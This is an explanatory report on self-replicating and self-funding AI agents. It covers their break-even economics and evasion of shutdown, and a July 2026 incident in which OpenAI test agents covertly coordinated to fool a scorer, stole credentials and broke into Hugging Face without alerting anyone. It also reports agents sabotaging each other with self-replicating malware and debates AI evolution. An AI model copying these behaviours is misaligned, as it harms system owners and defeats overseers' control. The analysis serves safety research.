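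A replicator would need to reach machines with data-centre chips to avoid the slowness of household devices. Zhou and Freeman call those chips a clear, high-value target. The transfer might look like ordinary AI work there, but the chips are expensive, and whoever pays for them has a reason to find out why one is busy. Unmonitored hardware tends to be too weak for fast copying, so a replicator that copied quickly would usually risk detection by the hardware's owner.

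## Agents that pay for their own computing

An agent that earned money could rent computers openly and start copies of itself on them without breaking into anything. A cloud company has little reason to evict a paying customer, whereas the owner of a captured chip would want it back.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that would sell services online, collect payment in a cryptocurrency wallet and spend the money on servers and access to a model. Whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls it, so the agent would not need a bank account. However much money it had, an agent running on one rented server would still stop if the hosting company closed its account. To be hard to remove, it would also have to start copies elsewhere faster than people took them down. Qu and colleagues consider such agents a near-term possibility but acknowledge that no complete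 example exists yet.

### The break-even condition

To break even, a copy needs an expected income at least equal to its costs over some period. Qu and colleagues count five costs: running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees, and work wasted on failed attempts. For an agent that runs its own model, the largest cost is probably renting a chip.

From 1 October 2026, the cloud company Nebius charges $4.50 an hour for an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. One H100 has enough memory for the smaller Qwen model in Palisade's experiment. Renting the chip around the clock costs $108 a day, so each copy must earn more than that to save anything.

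Growth requires a surplus. Let r be a copy's daily income, c its daily cost, and K the money it needs to start another copy. It can pay for that copy after

T = K/(r − c)

days. Both copies then start saving, so the population doubles every T days if nobody removes any. With a removal rate of d per day, a copy survives those T days with probability e^(−dT), and leaves two copies if it does. Numbers grow on average only if 2e^(−dT) is greater than 1, which means that the average lifetime, 1/d, must exceed T/0.693. If a new copy needs 30 days' rent to start with, K is $3,240:

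| Income per copy per day | Daily surplus | Days to pay for a new copy | Average lifetime needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $108 | $0 | never | – |
| $120 | $12 | 270 | 390 days |
| $150 | $42 | 77 | 111 days |
| $216 | $108 | 30 | 43 days |
| $324 | $216 | 15 | 22 days |

A paying agent that earns $150 a day has to last almost four months on average to replace itself, compared with the three hours calculated earlier for an agent that breaks into machines. Paying agents therefore copy themselves slowly unless their work is very profitable, but they may also be slow to be removed if they break no rules.

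An agent can cut its costs by renting a small server for its harness and paying a company for access to a model. At Nebius's new rates, a server with two virtual processors and four gigabytes of memory costs about $1.15 a day. Model fees are extra, and the model's owner can stop every copy of the agent by closing the agent's account.

There is little good evidence about what agents can earn. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's claim that an agent made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That is about $29 a day, enough to rent an H100 for a little over six hours. It might be enough to run the AI company MiniMax's M2.5 model instead. MiniMax says this costs about $1 an hour, or $168 a week, so the agent would have about $24 left after also paying for the small server.

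Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. At that rate, an agent makes 40 attempts for every paid job, so if each attempt costs $5, the job has to pay $200 for the agent to break even. Newer models would probably do better, but Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive test yet measures income and costs together.

Rents also change. Renting an H100 cost an average of just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 by August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. An agent that earned $60 a day and rented one H100 around the clock would have covered its rent in January but lost money by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year, so moving to older chips would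 not have avoided the increases.

### Servers that rent more servers

A program does not need a language model to reproduce by paying for computers. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, by Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), describes a fleet of rented servers that distribute freely licensed videos. Each server holds a Bitcoin wallet, and every 12 hours a fixed set of rules decides what it does:

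1. If its lease has less than two days left, it sends its remaining Bitcoin to the richest server it can find and lets the lease expire.
2. If the lease has less than 30 days left, it pays for an extension.
3. If it can afford a new server and still keep a reserve, it rents one, installs the software there and hands over 40% of its remaining Bitcoin.

The size of the reserve depends on an inherited number called caution. A server with a caution of 0.5 keeps a 90-day reserve, and one with the maximum of 0.9 keeps a 114-day reserve. Each new server's caution differs slightly and randomly from its parent's, and tends to move back towards 0.5.

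Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real software against simulated versions of the Bitcoin network and the server market. In one run, the first server received €10,000 and the fleet earned nothing. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last one expired on day 153. Reproducing without income used up the money sooner, since €10,000 would have kept a single server running for more than eight years at €98 a month.

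In a second run, the simulator paid the fleet ten times its rent, although a technical fault stopped about half the payments from arriving. To keep the fleet small enough for one workstation, the simulator suspended income when 60 servers were running and resumed it when the number fell to 40. Over 510 days, 268 servers started and 190 expired. The run shows that the mechanism works when money is plentiful, but not that people would pay for the service. The real fleet would depend on users' contributions. Dogariu and Pouwelse cite a study of an earlier file-sharing network in which 70% of users shared nothing.

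They conclude that selection favoured less cautious servers. After day 200, these servers reproduced about 50% faster while income was coming in, and they did not die faster when it stopped. But the make-up of the fleet does not clearly support this. On day 450, 40% of the servers were in the least cautious third of the range and 43% were in the most cautious third. With so few servers alive at once, chance could easily have outweighed a modest advantage.

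Every server in the fleet checks a code repository once a minute and installs any new version without verifying who wrote it, so whoever controls the repository can change or stop every server at once. Dogariu and Pouwelse list this as a risk and plan to replace the update mechanism with voting.

### Spore.fun

Agents have tried to reproduce in a market with real money, though the first experiments used simpler programs. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a self-copying program that its makers ran on a blockchain test network in 2022. In December 2024, Marvin Tong and the company Phala launched Spore.fun, in which language-model agents had to finance themselves or shut down. For *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong followed Spore.fun for four months, using the agents' posts, blockchain records and interviews with two of the developers.

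Each agent began by issuing a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token whose price depends almost entirely on popularity. It then promoted the token on the social network X and used the proceeds to rent computing from Phala. If the token's price times its total supply reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. If it didn't reach that target within a set period, such as two weeks, it had to shut down.

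An agent's offspring inherited a file of settings, such as how often to post and how to word its prompts, with random changes. The underlying language model was the same for all of them. Hu and Rong count five generations:

| Generation | Agents | Children per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

By May 2025, only the original agent was still running. An adapting lineage would tend to maintain or raise its rate of reproduction, but this one's fell below one child per agent by the third generation. The market for meme coins also cooled, so the later agents were not necessarily worse. The decline shows how much the agents' reproduction depended on traders' enthusiasm. One developer told Hu and Rong that the market was "so hot" that both second-generation agents, Adam and Eve, attracted speculators almost immediately.

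The original agent had about $114,000 in its wallet. If it could spend all of it, it could rent an H100 at Nebius's 2026 price for nearly three years without earning anything more. Its survival to May 2025 is therefore weak evidence that it had a lasting income.

The main threat came from traders known as snipers, who watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up each new token within moments, leaving little for anyone else. According to Hu and Rong, the snipers wiped out a whole generation of agents. The developers responded by spreading launches across seven candidate tokens, and later by launching tokens at random and abandoning any that attracted suspicious buying. Hu and Rong compare this to the arms races in Tierra, but Spore.fun's developers wrote its defences, as Kimwolf's did, whereas the programs in Tierra evolved their own.

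People intervened in other ways too. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that holders of a parent's token voted on the characteristics of its children. The developers could shut down any agent with a switch, and X could suspend an agent's account. Phala nevertheless advertises that the project's agents "evolve without human intervention".

Adam and Eve started with identical code, but after a period of separate conversations on X, Adam rejected human involvement in the design of its offspring and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to what each agent had stored in memory and to randomness in the model's output. A human, Tong, then wrote separate rules for the two families so that their descendants could inherit the difference. Memory also made the agents easy to manipulate. Hostile users repeated an insult until one agent began to repeat it.

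Spore.fun produced copies that paid for their own computing, at least for a time. But there is little evidence that inherited differences determined which agents reproduced, because Spore.fun had only 14 agents in total and the market changed faster than they did.

### Automaton: claims and records

In February 2026, Sigil Wen announced Automaton, an open-source harness meant to let an agent support itself. According to TBPN Digest's (2026) summary of Wen's account, an agent with a wallet can rent computing, buy web addresses, publish applications and pay for its own model without a person approving each step. Conway Research's *automaton*, the project's description of its software, claims that the agent improves and copies itself, needs no human operator, and stops existing if it cannot pay.

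There appears to be no reliable public record of how much these agents have earned, how long they have lasted, or whether one has ever paid for a copy of itself from its own income. According to the project's description, Wen bought more servers to house them. COAI Research's *Position* objects to the project's aims, criticising the project as a step towards human disempowerment, but adds no measurements.

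*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post written in the voice of an agent called Tiphis, is the closest thing to a report from a running agent. It describes more than 230 hours of operation on Wen's service. Nobody has verified the account, and running that long would not show that the agent broke even. At Nebius's rates, 230 hours on the small server described earlier cost about $11 before model fees, which a little starting money would cover.

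### From income to evolution

Self-funding agents would evolve if those with a surplus paid for copies of themselves and the copies inherited differences in how well they earn. The agents would then meet Lewontin's conditions, and the better earners would become more common. This argument does not depend on any of these projects succeeding.

Agents that keep notes could also pass on what they learn. Suppose an agent translates product manuals and finds that one type of client always disputes the bill. It can give its notes to the next copy, which avoids those clients from its first day. Genes do not transmit a parent's experience in this way, so useful changes might accumulate much faster than through random mutation, even if the model's weights never change. Selection would favour whatever makes money, including fraud. Some agents might specialise in cheating others, and a market could develop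 for services that check whom to trust.

This is a sound account of what could follow from a reliable surplus, but it assumes that the surplus exists and that agents pass on more good lessons than bad ones. Qu and colleagues note that agents often damage their existing abilities when they try to improve themselves, and a parent could pass on a poisoned memory like the one in Spore.fun as easily as a useful one.

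Ulrich's 2026 article in *AI and Ethics* explores similar possibilities through three scenarios of what he calls digital proto-life. In "Lamarck", named after the biologist who thought that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire, coding agents modify themselves. In "Remora", companion chatbots seek resources from the people attached to them. In "Mycelium", trading bots operate through a legal company whose rules are written in software, which gives them some of a company's powers. None of these programs has general intelligence. The scenarios are thought experiments about where present technology might lead, so they cannot show how likely these outcomes are.

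Ulrich proposes limits on replication rates, modelled on R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects at the start of an epidemic. For software, the equivalent is the copying rate divided by the removal rate. In Spore.fun, observers could count the offspring because each one issued a public token. A regulator would find it much harder to count agents that looked like ordinary cloud customers.

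### Competition and falling prices

A self-funding agent would have to compete with businesses that run the same models under supervision. Those businesses have bank accounts, established customers and someone to step in when an agent gets stuck. If a supervisor earns $320 a day and looks after 20 agents, supervision costs $16 a day per agent, about 15% of the rent for an H100. The unsupervised agent has the advantage only if a supervisor would add less than that to its daily income. On long or complicated jobs, a supervisor would probably add more.

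The business's owner also takes a profit, which an independent agent could reinvest in copies of itself. But Qu and colleagues expect the first self-funding agents will probably share their income with their developers. An agent that gives away half its surplus takes twice as long to pay for a copy, and a developer who shares the agent's wallet can cut off its money.

Qu and colleagues reply that an agent needn't be profitable at everything, since one narrow kind of work, or occasional periods of profit, would be enough. That answers the claim that such agents are impossible, but a narrow market also limits how many there can be, as the number of vulnerable machines limits infections in the epidemic model. If customers spend $100,000 a day on a service, it can support at most 925 copies at $108 a day each, even if the agents win every job.

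Growth would probably stop well before then. Each new copy adds to the supply of the same work, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of doing it. At that price an agent can survive but has nothing left to pay for offspring. Cheaper models would not solve this, because competitors can use them too. To keep reproducing, an agent would need an advantage that others couldn't quickly copy, or customers whose demand grew as prices fell.

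### Identity checks and shutdowns

Identity checks are an obstacle for an agent without a legal identity. In tests on models available in 2025, AISI found that agents could rent cloud machines but struggled to pass the checks companies use to verify customers. X also requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its developer tools.

Qu and colleagues point out that some providers of models and servers accept cryptocurrency, and that agents can already hire people through online platforms. An agent could therefore pay someone to lend it an identity. Identity checks would then raise the agent's costs and leave it with fewer suppliers, rather than stop it completely. If many copies of an agent relied on the same few suppliers, it would also be easier to remove them all at once.

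A population spread across many companies and countries would be harder to shut down. If hundreds of copies had separate accounts, customers and security arrangements, finding one would not necessarily expose the others. Police have often failed to eliminate criminal networks organised this way. But separation costs money, because each copy has to establish its own identity and reputation. Copies of one model may also behave alike, which could give investigators a pattern to search for.

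Stopping agents from renting large machines might be easier than stopping their income. A model that needs eight H100s would cost $864 a day to run at Nebius's price, and fewer companies rent out such machines than ordinary servers. METR studied a related problem in early 2026 with agents inside four AI companies. URIBurner's summary of that study, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, reports the main finding that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them highly robust against active attempts at shutdown. The study covered agents on their developers' own machines, so it does not settle how hard it would be to remove a population that pays for rented servers.

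### Who the buyers are

Agents could sell services to one another, but this would only move money around within the group and could not cover the cost of their computing. A hundred agents renting one H100 GPU each would together owe $10,800 a day. That money has to come from outside the group, which so far means from people and the businesses they run.

An agent could get money through fraud. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may find illegal work more profitable than honest work. There is some evidence that agents tend to take such shortcuts. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. But fraud also gives victims, payment companies and police a reason to look for the agent, and avoiding such attention is the main advantage of paying for computing.

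Self-funding agents attract less attention when they earn their money honestly. Customers could in principle cut off their income by refusing to buy from them, but they would first have to know that the seller had no owner, and they have little reason to ask when they get good work on time at a low price.

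## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: agents that organised themselves

Most of the agents described so far worked alone or under rules people wrote for them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. They divided up work and developed their own conventions, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, the public library of AI models.

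The main evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report and from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR investigation, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had records of the actions and reasoning of about 1,300 agents, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

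### From an impossible task to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each received a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

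Some of the tasks were impossible because exploiting the flaw did not give access to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They all got software packages from one shared store, where some noticed traces of other agents. Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 used the store to post a request for help. Others found it and replied, and three hours later 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

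The agents soon worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they set out to fool the scorer. OpenAI was not running that check, and METR concludes that the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

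This mistake led to the attack. The agents targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of records from other test runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next day, it found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to join in. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. The agents then downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure.

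### How it was found and stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later.

OpenAI had not yet realised that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research systems. OpenAI investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. When it asked Hugging Face to revoke them, it learned that they had already been revoked. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights this detail from OpenAI's own presentation. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and, by 23 July, had shut down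 nearly all work with that family of research models.

### A test for self-organisation

Judging whether the group organised itself requires setting aside what people supplied and checking whether the remaining order depended on contact between the agents. This check matters because agents running the same model may behave alike without any contact, as the Spiral Personas may have done.

| | What people set up | What arose among the agents |
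|---|---|---|
| Members | Tens of thousands of agents | About 1,200 joined the message board |
| Goal | Retrieve a flag through a given flaw | Find a way to fool the scorer that would work for everyone |
| Channel | A shared store of software packages | A message board, and later file sharing and mailboxes |
| Division of work | None across separate tasks | Assignments, coordinators and rules for objecting |

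People also shaped the agents' tendencies. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases, according to OpenAI, agents in training improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off, and training reinforced this. During one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The agents may also have treated one another's requests as instructions, the same weakness that lets self-copying prompts spread. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its commercial products. It later found that its standard product instructions and harness could make attacks on infrastructure in this test more than 100 times less likely.

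Still, nobody told these agents to cooperate with agents on other tasks or gave them roles. There is also direct evidence that contact between them produced much of the order. METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. It also found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. Similar thinking in separate agents would not explain those assignments.

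The agents' shared training and situation probably explain why there was a message board at all. Agents had left one another notes in the store since May. OpenAI erased them when it rebuilt the store on 6 July, and agents set up a new board the day after testing resumed. PHASEONE10841 started the main board about five hours later, without knowing that the other existed. METR adds that agents from other companies have improvised message boards too. But the messages themselves determined what the agents did with the board.

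### Leaders and conventions

On the morning of 9 July, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing allowance joined the board. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The successor organised hundreds of agents into projects, such as swapping the target program for an easier one or altering the records that the scorer was supposed to read. METR estimates that it sent about 20% of the assignments on the board that day, but its share had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were leading the Hugging Face attack.

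The group still counts as self-organised even though it had leaders, because the leaders came from within it and other agents made most of the assignments. Agents also joined projects without being told to. One decided to join a group working on resets without much thought about whether this would help with its own task.

The conventions developed by trial and error. An agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody posted in it. A few hours later, a different agent struggled with clutter on the main board and apparently invented mailboxes again. This time others copied the idea, and one noted in its reasoning that it was adopting a "new convention". On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing important messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents posted keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages that day, although at least one agent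 acted on a signature without checking it.

The agents' rules for objecting worked unevenly. In one team, only one agent was allowed to update a shared file. When the file disappeared and that agent did not respond, a teammate announced a countdown to leave time for a veto, then restored the file from its own copy. The first agent later thanked the teammate. Another agent invited objections to a risky proposal and went ahead when none came within about 40 seconds.

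These conventions and techniques were replicators, since agents copied them and some versions spread further than others. For example, at least three agents seem to have succeeded in faking entries in their own records before the agent whose method caught on, but they apparently did not post their methods in a form that others could easily use. The version that spread was a ready-made package. Other agents improved it twice, and about 7% of the agents in METR's records eventually used some version of it. METR warns that its timestamps may give the wrong order for who came first.

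Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the scorer handles that answer. Several agents left behind scripts that would report to the board once scoring began. They gained nothing from this, and a faulty script could have ruined their score. Coordinators recruited agents that had little computing time left and sometimes pressured them to go through with these experiments.

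METR did not notice agents living off the work of others. In Tierra, cheats invaded groups of social programs because cheating gave them more offspring. The agents on the message board did not reproduce, so sacrificing their own tasks could not reduce their number of offspring.

### Agents that declined

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

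METR describes one agent that identified the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Others set narrower limits. One kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset from a captured account, but first asked the board for consent. A third agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent that had asked did not send it.

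No agent alerted a human. METR's search found three to six that considered doing so, one of which dismissed the idea because reporting was not its task. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also finds no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. The agents could veto one another's actions, but they used vetoes to manage the project and almost never to question it.

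### What the agents were after

METR had an AI model list the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. Most gave several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain infrastructure or credentials for general use | 66 |
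| To explore whatever was there | 44 |
| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

METR concludes that understanding the scorer mattered more to the agents than stealing answers, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions. Nearly all the agents expressed an interest in both, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

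The list includes neither survival nor copying. But two-thirds of the agents aimed to get infrastructure or credentials without needing a specific use for them, as Omohundro's argument about the usefulness of resources would predict.

The table is weaker evidence than the traced messages. METR had no time to check the classifications in detail, and it had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the records. It warns that the model may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. During the period METR studied, the group never achieved its main aim of fooling the scorer, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

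### Whether any agent created another

OpenAI's system started the agents, and neither report describes one agent starting another. METR was not asked to look for this, so its report does not rule it out. The board grew as agents that were already running joined it, and OpenAI had launched those agents in batches. If there were at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them joined.

OpenAI's models can start helper agents when they have the official tool for it, but the reports don't describe the agents using that tool to enlarge this group. The agents did create accounts, scripts and running containers (packaged programs with their own settings). On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts and six containers that its models had made. Any of these would be a copy of an agent only if it included a running model, and neither report says that any did.

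The handover from PHASEONE10841 to its successor comes closest to reproduction. The successor inherited its predecessor's findings and continued its work, but OpenAI's system, rather than the predecessor, had started the successor and supplied its model.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, involved far more agents, but it is unclear how far they organised themselves. Its agents discussed their own consciousness and founded a religion. However, the security company Wiz reported in February that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, and that nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent.

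Although we can't tell from those figures what share of the posts people wrote or prompted, they do mean that a striking post is poor evidence of self-organisation unless we know what the agent's owner asked for. The Hugging Face incident involved far fewer agents, but it is much stronger evidence because investigators could read the agents' instructions and reasoning.

### Three agents with conflicting work

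In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments on what happens when agents must deal with one another as equals. In one, three instances of the same Claude model had to move a shared program from Python to a different programming language, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Each instance had its own virtual machine, and a fourth machine held the program. The three tasks contradicted one another, as *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) explains. The agents sabotaged one another and released self-replicating malware.

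Anthropic set up the conflict, so the experiment shows that agents can respond this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use. However, SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic designed the experiment to resemble behaviour it had already seen in real deployments. The malware was not a copy of Claude, but the agents apparently chose for themselves to use self-copying code to win a dispute over a programming job.

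Anthropic says that current agents work well together when they treat one another as tools, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals when there is no clear hierarchy. The agents on the OpenAI message board had no fixed hierarchy, but they cooperated for days. The most likely reason is that most of them had the same problem, so a solution found by one would have helped most of the others.

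### From coordination to reproduction

Coordination could make autonomous reproduction more likely by letting agents pool partial successes. Suppose that making a copy takes four stages, and an agent has a 5% chance of solving each one. A lone agent solves all four about six times in a million. If 100 agents try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.06%. But if they share every solution, the chance that at least one agent solves a given stage is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and the chance that the group solves all four is about 98%.

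This assumes that the agents fail independently and that all of them can use a shared solution. Agents running the same model tend to get stuck on the same problems, so the real gain would be smaller. But the Hugging Face attack did proceed this way. Different agents found the credentials, reproduced the first method of extracting data and got commands to run.

A group with unfinished work also has a reason to create more agents. PHASEONE10841 was running out of computing time and could pass on its research only because OpenAI happened to start an agent with the same task. If it could have started a successor itself, that would have served the same purpose. The agents that copied themselves on a Kubernetes cluster had a similar reason.

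The group would then need a model to run and a computer to run it on. Neither report describes an attempt to copy the research model's weights. Hugging Face stores many open-weight models, so a group like this could install one instead, as Claude did with Qwen in Palisade's experiment. The new agents would probably be less capable, but they could read the same message board and use the methods posted there.

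Deleting a group of agents is not enough if later agents can find what the group left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found security keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access.

But coordination can also make a group easier to remove. The agents depended on a few shared channels, and responders disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. Their traffic was also conspicuous, and had crashed the store on 4 July, before the attack began. A week before the crash, OpenAI's staff had traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

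## The argument that natural selection will take over, and the reply that AI is domesticated

During the July attack, OpenAI's agents copied one another's methods but, as far as investigators reported, did not copy themselves. Natural selection could therefore change which methods were common, but not what kind of agents used them. Some researchers expect natural selection to start changing AI systems themselves.

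*Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, makes the fullest case that natural selection will take over. Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry wrote it with Luc Steels, an AI and robotics researcher. The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Maarten Boudry, a Belgian philosopher, replied in PNAS in July that people still decide which AI systems to copy, as breeders do with dogs, and that they choose useful and docile ones.

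### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had made a similar case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Many earlier accounts of AI risk described a single very capable system that would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Hendrycks instead imagined many AI agents competing with one another. In such a population, behaviour that happens to help agents spread becomes more common, even if no agent is seeking power.

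Hendrycks argued from Lewontin's conditions that natural selection would act on AI, and that the danger is therefore a question of degree and no longer speculation. But a dairy herd also meets those conditions, and it evolves to give more milk. Meeting the conditions means that some traits will spread, but it doesn't determine which ones. Müller and colleagues try to work that out by asking who or what does the selecting.

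### The PNAS argument

Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution needs no genes or cells. It can act on any information that gets copied with inherited differences, if those differences affect how often copying happens.
2. AI systems increasingly fit this description, because people reuse, modify and combine the versions that perform best.
3. People can direct this evolution while they set the test of success and control reproduction. Müller and colleagues call these "breeder" conditions.
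4. In "ecosystem" conditions, success depends on spreading in an open environment, and selection favours whatever spreads, including cheating and deception.
5. AI could evolve much faster than organisms, because it can inherit what earlier versions learned and take up ready-made code.
6. Current research is moving AI closer to ecosystem conditions, and breeding for intelligence makes control harder to keep.

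They conclude that evolvable AI could become dangerous well before any system matches human intelligence across the board.

Breeding AI is already routine. Examples in The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* include Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which evolve better instructions for language models. AutoML-Zero began with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

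Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as closer to an ecosystem. It keeps an archive of coding agents, selects one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming problems. Successful versions join the archive and can become parents. As the agents get better at writing code, they also get better at improving their successors.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests and that none of these agents reproduces outside the experiment. He is right that this is breeding. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how much the source of variation has improved, but it isn't evidence that anyone has lost control.

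### Why selfishness might be the default

A variant that spends all its resources on copying itself usually leaves more copies than one that spends some of them helping unrelated neighbours. Natural selection has no foresight, so it favours the first variant even if the group later suffers. Müller and colleagues therefore expect selfish behaviour by default in an open environment, where "selfish" describes a trait's effect and implies no intention. They cite the parasites and cheats that evolved in Tierra, and the rabies virus, which alters the behaviour of far more intelligent animals in ways that help it spread.

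A successful replicator can also do harm without exploiting anyone. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, applies this to AI. Since AI and people share resources, an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later divert some of the resources people need to survive.

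The kinds of selfishness that evolve depend on what the environment permits, which is why Tierra had parasites of a kind that Avida's default rules exclude. Selection can also favour cooperation between relatives, or between individuals that return favours, as Boudry acknowledges in the 2025 essay *The Selfish Machine*. Copies of one model are as alike as identical twins, so selection might well favour agents that help their own copies. This would make the copies less selfish towards one another without making them any safer for people.

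### Inherited learning and borrowed code

Agents can use notes to pass on what they learn, and developers can pass it on by training the model, because every copy of the trained weights starts with what the original learned. Müller and colleagues call this Lamarckian inheritance. Developers can also save what a model has learned as an adapter, a small file of adjustments to its weights, and apply it to other copies of the model. They can also merge the weights of two models into one.

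Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by picking up a gene from another species, without waiting for the right mutation. Müller and colleagues draw a parallel with language models, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains. A model might predict which ability it needs to survive and replicate, then find and incorporate code that provides it. Iliopoulos and colleagues suggested in 2011 that malware could evolve by borrowing working functions, but they had no program that could choose them sensibly.

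Evolution can go much faster when a larger share of changes are useful. Suppose 1,000 copies each try one change per generation. If the changes are random and one in a million is useful, a useful change appears about once every 1,000 generations. If a model writes the changes and one in 1,000 is useful, one appears every generation on average.

The speed of improvement is a problem even when people do the selecting. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution with "agent-directed" evolution, in which a system influences how fast it improves. It warns that if a test rewards the wrong behaviour, a more capable system may arrive at that behaviour sooner without correcting the test.

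### The case for domestication

Boudry set out his position before the PNAS paper, in a 2025 paper with the philosopher Simon Friederich called *The Selfish Machine*, the same title as his essay. They accept that AI systems evolve in a broad sense but distinguish domestication from blind selection. An article on Human Progress explains that the difference is who controls reproduction. People put down dogs that attack humans, or at least do not breed from them, so dogs have evolved to suit people. Animals that escape and choose their own mates are feral, and house cats are only partly domesticated.

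By this standard, AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. Companies, customers and regulators all press for obedient and helpful systems, sometimes making them annoyingly cautious or flattering. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they went feral and reproduced without supervision, but they dispute that competition between companies already amounts to feral reproduction of that kind.

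Müller and colleagues argue in their April paper that nobody centrally controls the copying of open-weight models. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, done by many people with different aims, and that medieval farmers also bred without a central programme. Boudry adds that variety in what people want makes it less likely that one dangerous type will take over.

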